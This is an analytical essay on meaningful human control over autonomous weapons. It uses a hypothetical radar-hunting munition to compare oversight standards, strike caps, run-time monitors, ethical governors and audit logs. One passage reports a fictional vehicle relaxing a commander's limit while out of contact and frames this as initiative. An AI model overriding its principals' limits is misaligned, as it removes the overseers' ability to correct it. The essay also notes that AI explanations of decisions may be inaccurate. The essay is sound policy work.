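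The paper set three requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted this control over each attack. One attack may include several objects, but in its view control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

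The idea spread quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. But many people dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that this left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Governments have also adopted looser wording, such as the GGE's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the "appropriate levels" of human judgement in US policy.

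### What the user has to know

In a briefing paper for the 2016 UN meeting, Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, set out four conditions:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
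- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Predictable technology is therefore not enough, because the user also has to know what is transmitting in the valley. Like the ICRC, Roff and Moyes hold that a wider area or a longer operation makes outcomes harder to predict. They do not say how much of each condition is enough, which they regard as partly a political choice.

Moyes later suggested a test in Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi's *Article 36 Podcast episode 5* (2021). Before people use a weapon, they should be able to explain which external conditions will trigger it. The commander of the rule-based munition can describe the frequency band, the pulse pattern and the threshold. If a neural network scores the signals, the commander may be able to say only that the munition attacks things that resemble military radars, which doesn't identify the trigger. Moyes thought that this might make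 some forms of machine learning unacceptable for building target profiles. His test could exclude a learned receiver even if it made fewer mistakes than a rule that everyone understood.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a theory of the purpose of such conditions. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

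The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts around it, and to respond correctly if those facts change. One of their examples is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It answered correctly as long as the wolves stood in snow, but it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

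For the munition, the commander's reasons are to destroy an enemy radar and to spare civilians. To track these reasons, the munition would have to fly on if the transmitter were a civilian weather radar, and hold fire if a family moved in next to the military radar. It would not hold fire for the family, because its receiver detects only radio signals. A good test record cannot show whether a munition tracks the commander's reasons. After 100 perfect test sorties, a munition with learned targeting might still be attacking the strongest transmitter, whether or not it is an enemy radar.

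People can improve tracking by changing the setting as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on a road with separate cycle lanes. Similarly, the commander could send the munition only to a stretch of desert with no houses or civilian transmitters. She could then be less sure how the munition would respond to civilians, but would need to be more sure that none would arrive during the two-hour search.

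The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander's responsibility for a strike can trace back to the launch, even if she could do nothing afterwards.

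Tracing can fail even when somebody knows each relevant fact. Suppose the munition's designer knows that it often mistakes one model of weather radar for a military radar, but assumes that commanders will check for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch, but reads "98 per cent specificity" in the manual and concludes that only 2 per cent of strikes will go wrong, forgetting how much that share depends on the number of other emitters. Neither of them both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe such a case as a responsibility gap.

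Critics can object that the theory is too flexible to settle disputes. It does not specify whose reasons the system must track, which reasons are relevant, or how reliably it must respond to them, so two governments could apply it to the same munition and disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that such disagreements are about which norms the system should follow. They also accept that a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon and use it for a crime, because control makes someone answerable for an attack but does not make the attack lawful. If she launches the weapon into a town because she knows it cannot spare civilians, it does what she wants and she is plainly culpable.

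### Matching control to the weapon

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey bases his account of control on the psychology of the operator. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* distinguishes quick, automatic thinking, which jumps to conclusions and suppresses doubt, from slower deliberation, which needs time and attention, and ranks five levels of control by how much deliberation they allow. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of his scale but, unlike him, argue that no single level suits every weapon.

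| Level | Division of work | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions, such as targets that people chose during planning |
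| 4 | Software attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions for defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless very tight limits on area and time make the choice of target a person's own |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a person still approves every attack, because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by the engineer Missy Cummings on supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who could only approve or reject it became significantly less accurate. On this view, an operator who compares three signals on a map has more control than one who sees a single signal and an "approve" button.

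The strongest objection to Sharkey's scheme is that it would prohibit the guns that defend ships against missiles, and few people find those guns troubling. A crew has seconds to act and often cannot deliberate. His psychological argument still holds, since a hurried veto is no more thoughtful on a ship than anywhere else. But the example suggests that these guns are acceptable mainly because of what they shoot at and where, rather than because someone is watching them.

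Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that people keep three roles in every use of a weapon: preventing unlawful harm when the machine fails, remaining criminally responsible for violations, and making the moral decisions that affect people's lives. The level of control this requires depends on what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. States would agree on rules that set the level for particular weapon features and settings. Any weapon without an agreed exception would need level 1 or 2.

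The radar-hunting munition would probably not get an exception, because it is offensive, loiters, and searches for targets that nobody has identified beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that during the Harpy's flight of up to nine hours, an enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital. The munition would need a data link and an operator who chooses among the signals it reports.

The Brimstone is a British missile that can search for targets inside a box set by its user. An early version worked only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let crews select targets with a laser. This shows that a military may want more control for its own reasons, though a search box might be enough in other campaigns.

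An air force could object that the strict default would stop it from using the munition where it is most useful, because an enemy with good air defences will probably jam the link. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that their default still allows missiles that guide themselves to a target a person has already selected, even without a link. The force would lose only the ability to send a weapon to find its own targets. A harder problem is that the exceptions to the default need international agreement. If states cannot agree, the default protects civilians only from the countries that accept it, and the others set their own rules.

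### Does planning count as control?

Pilots of crewed aircraft sometimes have less control than people imagine. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by the researcher Merel Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy cloud and rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the right moment. A satellite-guided bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target or makes a legal assessment of it.

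The pilot's role looks much like that of the operator who presses "approve" if we consider only what happens in the cockpit. Ekelhof, whose research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that the cockpit is the wrong place to look for human control. Intelligence staff identified the compound, lawyers and a commander approved it, and specialists chose the weapon. Control is distributed among them, and there may be no single decisive moment. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), concludes that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

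This is a good reason to look beyond the last person to act when assessing human control. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* makes a similar point using a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. It examines how much control the designers, the campaign planner who authorised strikes in remote areas, and the operator each had.

But in the F-16 case, somebody in the planning process chose that particular compound and considered who might be near it. With the munition, the planners chose a type of target and an area, and nobody chose the specific radar it hits. Adding more people to the process does not change this if none of them knows which radar it will be. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They think the government's view has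 some merit for targets that people have already located, but little for targets that a weapon finds later.

Ekelhof would reply that distributed control is a way of finding out where people make decisions, and that she isn't claiming those decisions are always good enough. She accepts that meaningful human control could still help set the threshold for acceptable conduct. Her approach could therefore reveal that nobody examined the surroundings of a possible target, but judging whether that matters would require a separate standard.

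Planning can also fail when the target is fixed. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. Faulty maps had led planners to the wrong coordinates. Several people checked the target, but they relied on the same bad information and missed the mistake.

Roff and Moyes reject high-level planning as a substitute for judgement about each attack. They place this duty with tactical commanders, who are close enough to events to know the setting, and say that a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a new human order and legal judgement. The weak point is the word "attack", because they acknowledge that its practical limits are unsettled. If a general could count twenty munitions searching a province for ten days as a single attack, one approval would satisfy the requirement. Roff and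 Moyes want the demand for human control to prevent the term from covering so much.

A sensible test of human control is how much of what the planners knew will still be true when the weapon strikes. Coordinates for a concrete bunker may be good for months. A report that no civilians are near a mobile radar may be out of date within the hour, so planning gives less control over a munition aimed at the radar, even if the planners were equally careful.

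### Can a good average replace foresight?

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws a different lesson from human error than Sharkey. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People under time pressure often make poor decisions, so requiring them to approve or watch an attack may add little protection. In 1994, US fighter pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

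Cummings wants certification at two points. A senior decision-maker should certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and tests should show that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She thinks Tomahawks already meet this standard for well-mapped, fixed targets such as buildings. If a weapon could meet it for moving targets, she believes militaries would be obliged to use it.

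A certificate describes a weapon's performance over many attacks, but a commander has to decide about one. Suppose crews attack the wrong object on 2 per cent of sorties, wherever they fly, while the munition does so only near a certain model of weather radar, where it fails half the time. If 2 per cent of sorties take place near such a radar, the munition's overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is half the crews' rate. But a commander who knows that her valley contains the radar would face a 50 per cent risk of error if she used the munition, compared with 2 per cent if she sent a crew.

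Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against relying on averages for the same reason. Even if autonomous weapons outperformed soldiers overall, they would not do so in every situation, and a person might catch some of the mistakes. The other two roles they assign to people concern criminal responsibility and moral decisions, which a low error rate does not address.

Cummings could reasonably reply that her standard compares performance "in similar circumstances", so certifiers could approve the munition for open desert and exclude areas with that weather radar. But narrower certificates require more testing. Testers need about 150 sorties without an error to show that the error rate is below 2 per cent, so they need about 3,000 to certify twenty kinds of setting separately. They also have to know which differences between settings matter. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to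 test learned systems for possible errors or predict when computer vision would misidentify something, and that nobody had solved certification.

Average error rates are the best available guide when nobody can tell a dangerous sortie from a safe one. A commander who then rejects the munition in favour of a crew with twice its error rate will probably cause more mistaken strikes. Her judgement becomes valuable when she knows something about the setting that the average doesn't reflect, so a certificate is most useful to her if it lists the settings where errors occurred. Deveraux (2026), a US military monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, treats certification as one of several pillars for rules on their use, which is easier to defend than relying on certification alone.

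### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines. Many Western armies use mission command to direct people whose actions officers cannot predict in detail. A commander explains the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a system of advance instructions modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

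A commander might order an autonomous weapon to destroy the air-defence radars in an area before dawn, stay away from a village and report anything it cannot identify. That one order could cover many attacks. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive and depends on communication links that an enemy can jam. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Roff and Moyes define it more broadly, allowing another system to provide the timely intervention, so part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

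The proposal differs more on prediction. Hepworth and colleagues want designers and soldiers to shape the machine's decisions rather than try to predict each of its actions, which they think may be impossible in some circumstances. Designers and soldiers would do this by giving the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the commander's own legal, ethical and military considerations. The commander would still have to understand what the machine can do before giving it an order, and the machine would still have to behave predictably within its setting.

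Their fictional example shows how much human control depends on the constraints. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to notify the commander if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, detects that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway because the mission's purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision when the message gets through. Hepworth and colleagues present the decision as the kind of initiative that a good human subordinate would show.

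The obvious worry is that the vehicle relaxed a limit when nobody could stop it. A human subordinate may do the same, but usually shares the commander's background and can be punished for a bad decision. A machine might also have learned a different objective from the one the commander intended. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the order required notification rather than permission, and that a commander could make some limits absolute. She would then have to decide in advance which limits the machine may trade against the mission, and be confident that it will never cross the others. The 7 per cent detour did the wounded soldier no harm, but a munition that overshot its 10 km search area by the same proportion could reach a village 700 metres outside it.

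## Which limits hold when behaviour cannot be fully predicted?

A commander who cannot predict which radar a munition will attack can still limit how far it flies, how long it searches and how many times it strikes. These limits hold even in situations nobody foresaw, provided the mechanisms that enforce them work. A munition with one warhead can make at most one wrong strike, and testers can know this without the thousands of error-free flights they need to show that wrong strikes are rare.

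Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This harm depends on how dangerous the task and surroundings are, and on the time between failure and correction. Designers and commanders can reduce the danger and shorten the time without knowing whether the failure will come from a software fault, a hacker or an unfamiliar transmitter. They must still forecast what the system could encounter within the limits and whether the limits will work, but predicting that a clock will end a munition's search after two hours is much easier than predicting what the munition will find.

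*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, sorts the limits into three groups. The first restricts the weapon, for example its targets, area and duration. The second controls the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out. The third covers human supervision, including the means to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three in most circumstances to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and still exercise their own judgement over the use of force.

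### What, where and for how long

A limit on target types reduces uncertainty about what the weapon will hit. If a munition may attack only military radars, the commander does not have to judge the status of every truck and building in the area. A narrower target profile reduces the uncertainty further, but the weapon will then miss new models of enemy radar.

The limit fails when a target's legal protection changes but its appearance to the sensor does not. A tank gives off the same heat after its crew has climbed out to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that technical target profiles alone cannot prevent unlawful attacks. They think a weapon aimed at people would probably always need human supervision or direct control, while one aimed at objects might do without it in a few narrow circumstances. Planners can also program a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals,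 but the list won't include a clinic that opened after it was compiled.

A limit on area reduces uncertainty about where the weapon will strike and gives intelligence staff a definite place to search for civilians. It fails if the munition's navigation drifts. Fragments can also cross the boundary, so a warhead that explodes 10 metres inside it can kill someone 10 metres outside. Planners should therefore keep the boundary away from the nearest house by at least the navigation error plus the warhead's lethal radius.

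Civilians may also move into the area. At sea and in the air, forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones, and on land they can put up barriers and warning signs, but fences and signs around minefields did not keep civilians safe. A commander whose munition is searching far behind enemy lines usually cannot fence off the area, and can only choose one that is likely to stay free of civilians.

A limit on duration leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a two-hour search is

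1 − e<sup>−2/4</sup> ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. For a half-hour search it is about 12 per cent. The calculation fails if arrivals come in bursts, as they would if a nearby town evacuated. The limit also has a military weakness, because an enemy who learns of it can keep the radars switched off for two hours.

### Twelve strikes or three

Suppose a group of munitions strikes 4 targets a minute, and a fault makes every strike wrong. The supervisor takes 2 minutes to notice, and the abort command takes 1 minute to arrive. The number of wrong strikes before the abort takes effect is

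4 × (2 + 1) = 12

A better radio helps only a little, because even an instant abort would come after 8 strikes. A limit of 3 strikes without renewed approval stops the group before the supervisor has noticed anything.

The cap does not depend on anyone's attention, but the renewal does. A supervisor who needs two minutes to notice an error but approves the next three strikes after ten seconds has not checked the previous three. If she takes the full two minutes and her approval takes another minute to arrive, each round of three strikes lasts 3 minutes and 45 seconds, including 45 seconds of strikes. The group then averages 0.8 strikes a minute instead of 4.

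Even a careful supervisor may renew approval for a faulty group. If the fault affects one strike in four at random, the chance that all three strikes in a round are correct is 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or about 42 per cent. She would then find nothing wrong and reasonably approve three more. The cap limits the number of strikes between checks, but limiting the total requires a separate maximum for the whole mission.

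Designers have to specify whether a cap on strikes applies to each munition or to the whole group. If ten munitions can each strike several times and each has its own cap of 3, the group can make 30 strikes. A cap of 3 for the whole group requires the munitions to share a count, which they may be unable to do if they lose contact. One solution is to divide the allowance before launch by arming only three munitions and limiting each to one strike.

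The strictest cap allows one strike per approval, which keeps a person in the loop for every attack. Scharre calls this a natural fail-safe because the operator can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. At the other extreme, an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

### Fixed parameters and ways to stop

These limits do little if the weapon can change them. When designers fix the mission parameters, the commander knows they will be the same in the munition's second hour as at launch. A rule against only significant changes, like the one in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, could let small changes add up to a large one. A munition that enlarges its search area by 2 per cent ten times ends up with an area 22 per cent larger.

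The chair's September 2026 revision used the word "material" throughout, according to a United Nations transcript, but it is still unclear whether several small changes can together count as a material one. Designers can avoid the problem by having the software compare every proposed change with the original orders instead of the latest version of them.

Fixing the parameters also locks in any mistakes. If a planner enters the wrong coordinates, the munition will search the wrong valley for two hours. An abort command lets people stop it if they notice a mistake or receive new information after launch. Suppose the link works on 80 per cent of flights and the supervisor notices 70 per cent of errors in time. The supervisor could then abort 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of flights with errors. If jamming left a working link on only 10 per cent of flights, that would fall to 7 per cent.

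Good supervision also takes more people than the word "autonomous" suggests. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The formula calls for one person per drone, one per payload, and a safety officer, so twenty drones with one payload each need 41 people. A force that bought the drones to save personnel would probably find that number hard to accept. Errors go unnoticed when the team is too small, though coordination suffers when it is too large.

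Self-deactivation can work without a communications link. The weapon stops, destroys itself or returns to a chosen place when it leaves its area, exceeds its time limit or detects a malfunction. But a munition in flight cannot simply stop, and it may endanger people if it destroys itself over a village. The fault that makes self-deactivation necessary could also disable it, which is a good reason to give the mechanism its own timer and power supply.

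Designers must also decide what the munition does if it loses contact with its supervisor. If it abandons the mission after 30 seconds without a signal, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the supervisor cannot stop it during the jamming. The GGE's December draft could allow either choice. Under its wording, weapons should be capable of being deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruct, so a munition with a self-destruct timer but no radio link could arguably comply.

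### A simple checker for a complicated controller

A run-time monitor can enforce some limits. It is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks a system's actions during operation and overrides those outside set limits. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes an influential design called Simplex. In an aircraft that uses Simplex, an untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, normally does the steering. Many times a second, a simple checker works out whether a fallback controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits if the untrusted controller carried on for one more step. If not, the fallback takes over. The fallback may fly less efficiently, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.

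The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that prevents crashes into the ground in a similar way, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted escape path with a terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid a crash.

The checker has to act before the munition reaches a limit. Suppose the munition flies straight at the boundary of its area at 50 metres per second. Its tightest turn has a radius of 400 metres, so it will travel another 400 metres towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. A one-second delay in the fallback's response adds 50 metres, and a position error can add up to 50 more. The fallback must take over while the munition is still 500 metres from the boundary. In an area of 10 km by 10 km, the untrusted controller can fly freely only in the inner 9 km by 9 km, or 81 per cent of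 the total.

In return, engineers can prove that the munition will stay inside the boundary without knowing the neural network's weights. They can retrain the network without redoing the proof, as long as the checker, the fallback and the airframe stay the same. They can also guarantee a minimum height, or a minimum separation between two aircraft if each has reliable information about the other's position and speed.

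Like any proof about the area limit, the guarantee depends on how accurate the position estimate is. Engineers could allow for a 3 km position error from jamming, but the untrusted controller could then fly freely in only about a tenth of the area.

It is hard to build this kind of check for whether someone is a civilian. A checker that enforces a minimum height can compare an altimeter reading with a set number, and it has a safe response, which is to climb. No sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. The checker would have to recognise people and interpret their behaviour, which would take the same kind of complicated, learned software it was meant to check, and it might make the same mistakes. From 500 metres away, a farmer guarding goats with a rifle may look like a fighter. Holding fire is also not always safe, for example when a ship is under attack.

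Engineers can replace the question with one that a simple checker can answer, such as whether the aim point is within 500 metres of a mapped hospital. This check would protect many patients, but not someone on a road 600 metres from the hospital.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious monitor in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007). He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It would check every attack proposed by a robot's software before the weapon could fire. Programmers would write the laws of war and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. The governor would permit an attack only if an obligation required it and no prohibition ruled it out. It would then look for a weapon and firing position that kept expected civilian harm proportionate.

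Arkin and his colleagues later tested a prototype in simulation. One scenario drew on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when a US drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. A ban on attacks in cemeteries suits a simple checker, since planners can mark cemeteries on a map.

Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. Soldiers do make deadly mistakes and commit atrocities, so the argument is serious, but it depends on the robot having reliable information about whom it is about to attack.

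Noel Sharkey objects that robots lack the sensing and reasoning needed to distinguish civilians from combatants. Adding rules does not solve this, because if the system misidentifies wedding guests as fighters, the governor that checks each attack against the rules can apply them all correctly and still permit the attack.

Proportionality is also a problem, because the software needs numbers to compare expected civilian deaths with the value of destroying a radar, and the law does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Whoever enters the numbers makes much of the moral decision before knowing the circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues similarly warn that relying too much on sensor data and programming can undermine the value judgements that the law requires of people.

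Defenders of the governor can reply that it is useful even if it prevents only some unlawful attacks. If it can refuse attacks but never start them, adding it to a weapon should not cause additional wrong strikes, provided people use the weapon as before. But commanders who trust the governor may use the weapon in places where wrong strikes would otherwise be three times as common, and then even a governor that prevents half of them would leave the total half as high again as before. The governor is easier to defend as an extra check on attacks that people have already judged acceptable than as a reason to let the weapon make the judgement.

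### Jamming and fast attacks

Limits often disadvantage a force most when it faces a capable enemy. Jamming can disrupt both satellite navigation and the radio link, so a force could lose the area limit and the abort command at the same time. Other limits depend only on equipment inside the munition.

| Limit | What it relies on in flight | Possible effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The munition's receiver | Missed targets or false matches |
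| Area | An estimate of position | The munition leaves the area undetected |
| Duration | An onboard clock | None |
| Strikes by one munition | An onboard counter | None |
| Strikes by the group | Messages between munitions | The shared count fails |
| Abort | A link to the supervisor | The command does not arrive |

Boulanin and colleagues recommend that users who expect jamming rely more on restrictions set in advance. For example, the munition could search for two hours while it has a link, but for no more than 20 minutes after losing it. With civilian vehicles arriving once every four hours on average, the chance that one arrives in those 20 minutes is about 8 per cent. Jamming would then shorten the search without ending it immediately, but the supervisor could not stop a wrong strike during that time.

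Fast attacks leave even less time for supervision. If a ship detects a missile 20 km away flying at 700 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 29 seconds. A supervisor who needs two minutes to notice an error cannot intervene in time, and a ship limited to three shots could be sunk if ten missiles are coming. Boulanin and colleagues argue that in such cases the crew needs stricter limits on the weapon and its environment to make up for weak supervision.

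For example, the crew could let the ship's gun fire automatically only at objects flying faster than 300 metres per second. Airliners cruise at about 250, so this rule would exclude them as long as the radar measured speed correctly. But it would also exclude the many anti-ship missiles that fly no faster than an airliner. The designers could add a rule that lets the gun fire at slower objects flying towards the ship just above the waves, which would still exclude airliners but might include helicopters. Friendly fighters can exceed 300 metres per second, so the crew would also have to keep them away or be able to identify them reliably.

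Limits can also lead to deaths when a force is attacking. Suppose it must destroy 20 radars before its aircraft arrive in 10 minutes. At 4 strikes a minute, the munitions need 5 minutes. If they must stop after every 3 strikes and wait 3 minutes for renewed permission, they need about 23 minutes, and the pilots would have to turn back or fly past working radars.

Different missions need different limits. A force might allow 20 strikes under one approval in open desert, with a narrow target profile, recent intelligence and no civilian transmitters nearby, but require approval for each strike near a town. At a 2019 workshop in Stockholm, experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded afterwards that probably no single combination of limits would suit every situation.

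A commander under pressure can abuse this flexibility by describing almost any mission as exceptional. A force can reduce that risk by deciding before the operation which limits a commander may relax and which must become stricter in exchange. The stricter limit must guard against the same danger as the relaxed one. If the commander raises the cap from 3 strikes to 20, for example, a shorter search will not help against a fault that makes every strike wrong, because the group can make all 20 in five minutes.

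## What can audit establish after an attack?

In the 47th minute of its search, the radar-hunting munition dives on a civilian weather radar. The munition stayed within its limits on area, time and strikes, because the radar was inside the permitted area and the munition was allowed one strike. An auditor now has to work out why it attacked this radar and whether other munitions will do the same.

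The auditor needs to know which software version the munition was running, because an update the week before may have changed how it scores signals. She also needs the settings (target profile, match threshold, mode, area and time limit) and the signals that reached the receiver. The record should list every candidate target, including those the munition rejected, with a confidence value for each. It should also contain every human command, with its time and what the display was showing. She needs other evidence of the outcome, such as satellite images or witness accounts, because the munition would log "military radar, 0.86" whether or not that was correct.

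Thomas Keeley, an engineer whose company sells decision-making software, distinguishes auditability from traceability in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. Auditability lets engineers understand a fault well enough to fix it. Traceability connects the system's behaviour to the people who set the policies behind it, so that they can answer for it. The British reading of "traceable" in the GGE was narrower, covering only a system's data and decision logic.

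### Replaying the strike

With a full record, the auditor can run the same software on the recorded signals and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What the auditor does | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compares the dive with the specification | The software dived on a score below its threshold, or the specified profile fits weather radars as well as military ones |
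| Data | Looks for this radar model in the training recordings, then retrains the receiver with it added | The recordings lack the model, and its score falls from 0.86 to 0.4 after retraining |
| Settings | Replays the flight with the approved threshold | The crew had loaded 0.8 instead of 0.9, and at 0.9 the munition flies on |
| Choice of area | Compares the area with the intelligence available at launch | The weather radar was on the commander's map |

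The data test needs a control, because retraining can change a network's scores even without new recordings. The auditor should also retrain on the old data and see whether the score falls anyway.

An audit may find more than one cause. Suppose the radar model was new to the receiver, the crew had loaded the wrong threshold, and the commander had the radar on her map but did not act on it. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the strike. The auditor cannot divide the blame from replay alone, and needs to know what each person should have done. The crew clearly erred by departing from an approved setting. Whether the commander was careless depends on whether anyone had told her that the munition could mistake weather radars for military ones.

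Replay also stops being reliable after the point where the munition would have behaved differently. At a threshold of 0.9, it would have kept flying into a 48th minute, for which there are no recorded signals. The auditor can conclude that this strike would not have happened, but cannot tell whether the flight would have ended harmlessly.

### What the explosion destroys

The dive usually destroys the munition and its memory. The launch station still has a record of the software version, the settings and the search area, plus any data the munition sent back. If jamming cut the link in the 30th minute, the station has no data from the last 17 minutes, including the score that triggered the dive.

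The auditor can still compare the settings with the approved ones and the area with the intelligence. She can also test an identical munition on a bench with a recording of the same radar model. If that munition scored 0.86, a false match would be the likely explanation, but the test would not prove that the lost munition received the same signal or had an accurate fix on its own position.

Designers could have the munition transmit its candidate targets and their scores just before it dives, but jamming that blocks an abort command would also block this transmission. A recorder tough enough to survive the explosion would add weight and land in enemy territory, where the enemy could read the target profile from it.

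### Black boxes and tamper-evident logs

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the machine's internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for such a recorder in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

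The draft would need changes to suit a weapon. New records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full, so a recorder with room for 6,000 records, writing ten a second, would keep only the last ten minutes of the munition's flight and lose the records of most candidates the munition had rejected. The draft makes the field for a decision and its reason optional and has no standard field for confidence values, though manufacturers can add their own.

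The draft also protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the data. This reveals accidental damage, but someone who changes a recorded threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 can calculate a new checksum to match. A tamper-evident log uses a cryptographic hash instead. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. If each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting an entry breaks the chain. The log's owner could still rebuild the whole chain, so somebody outside the organisation must hold a copy of the latest hash. A matching hash then shows that nobody has altered the record since that copy was made, but not that the recorded sensor readings were correct.

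Investigators also need testimony. In the mock accident described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteer investigators interviewed the exoskeleton's wearer and witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the black-box data. A weapon's log can record when an operator pressed "approve", but investigators would have to ask her what she thought the figure 0.86 meant.

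### A record is not an explanation

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning so that investigators could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for software such as Arkin's ethical governor, which checks attacks against written rules, because the log can list the rule that allowed the attack. But if a neural network scored the signal, the auditor could have every intermediate number and reproduce the score of 0.86 exactly without learning which feature of the signal mattered.

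Designers could add a program that explains each decision in words. Winfield and colleagues hope that black-box data will help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", though they note that a robot that reads its own recorder breaks the one-way rule. A bigger problem is that the explanation may be wrong, because the program may have learned to write convincing accounts from only the signal and the decision, without access to the calculation between them. Friedl and colleagues' proof about systems that answer in words also applies, since feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest report.

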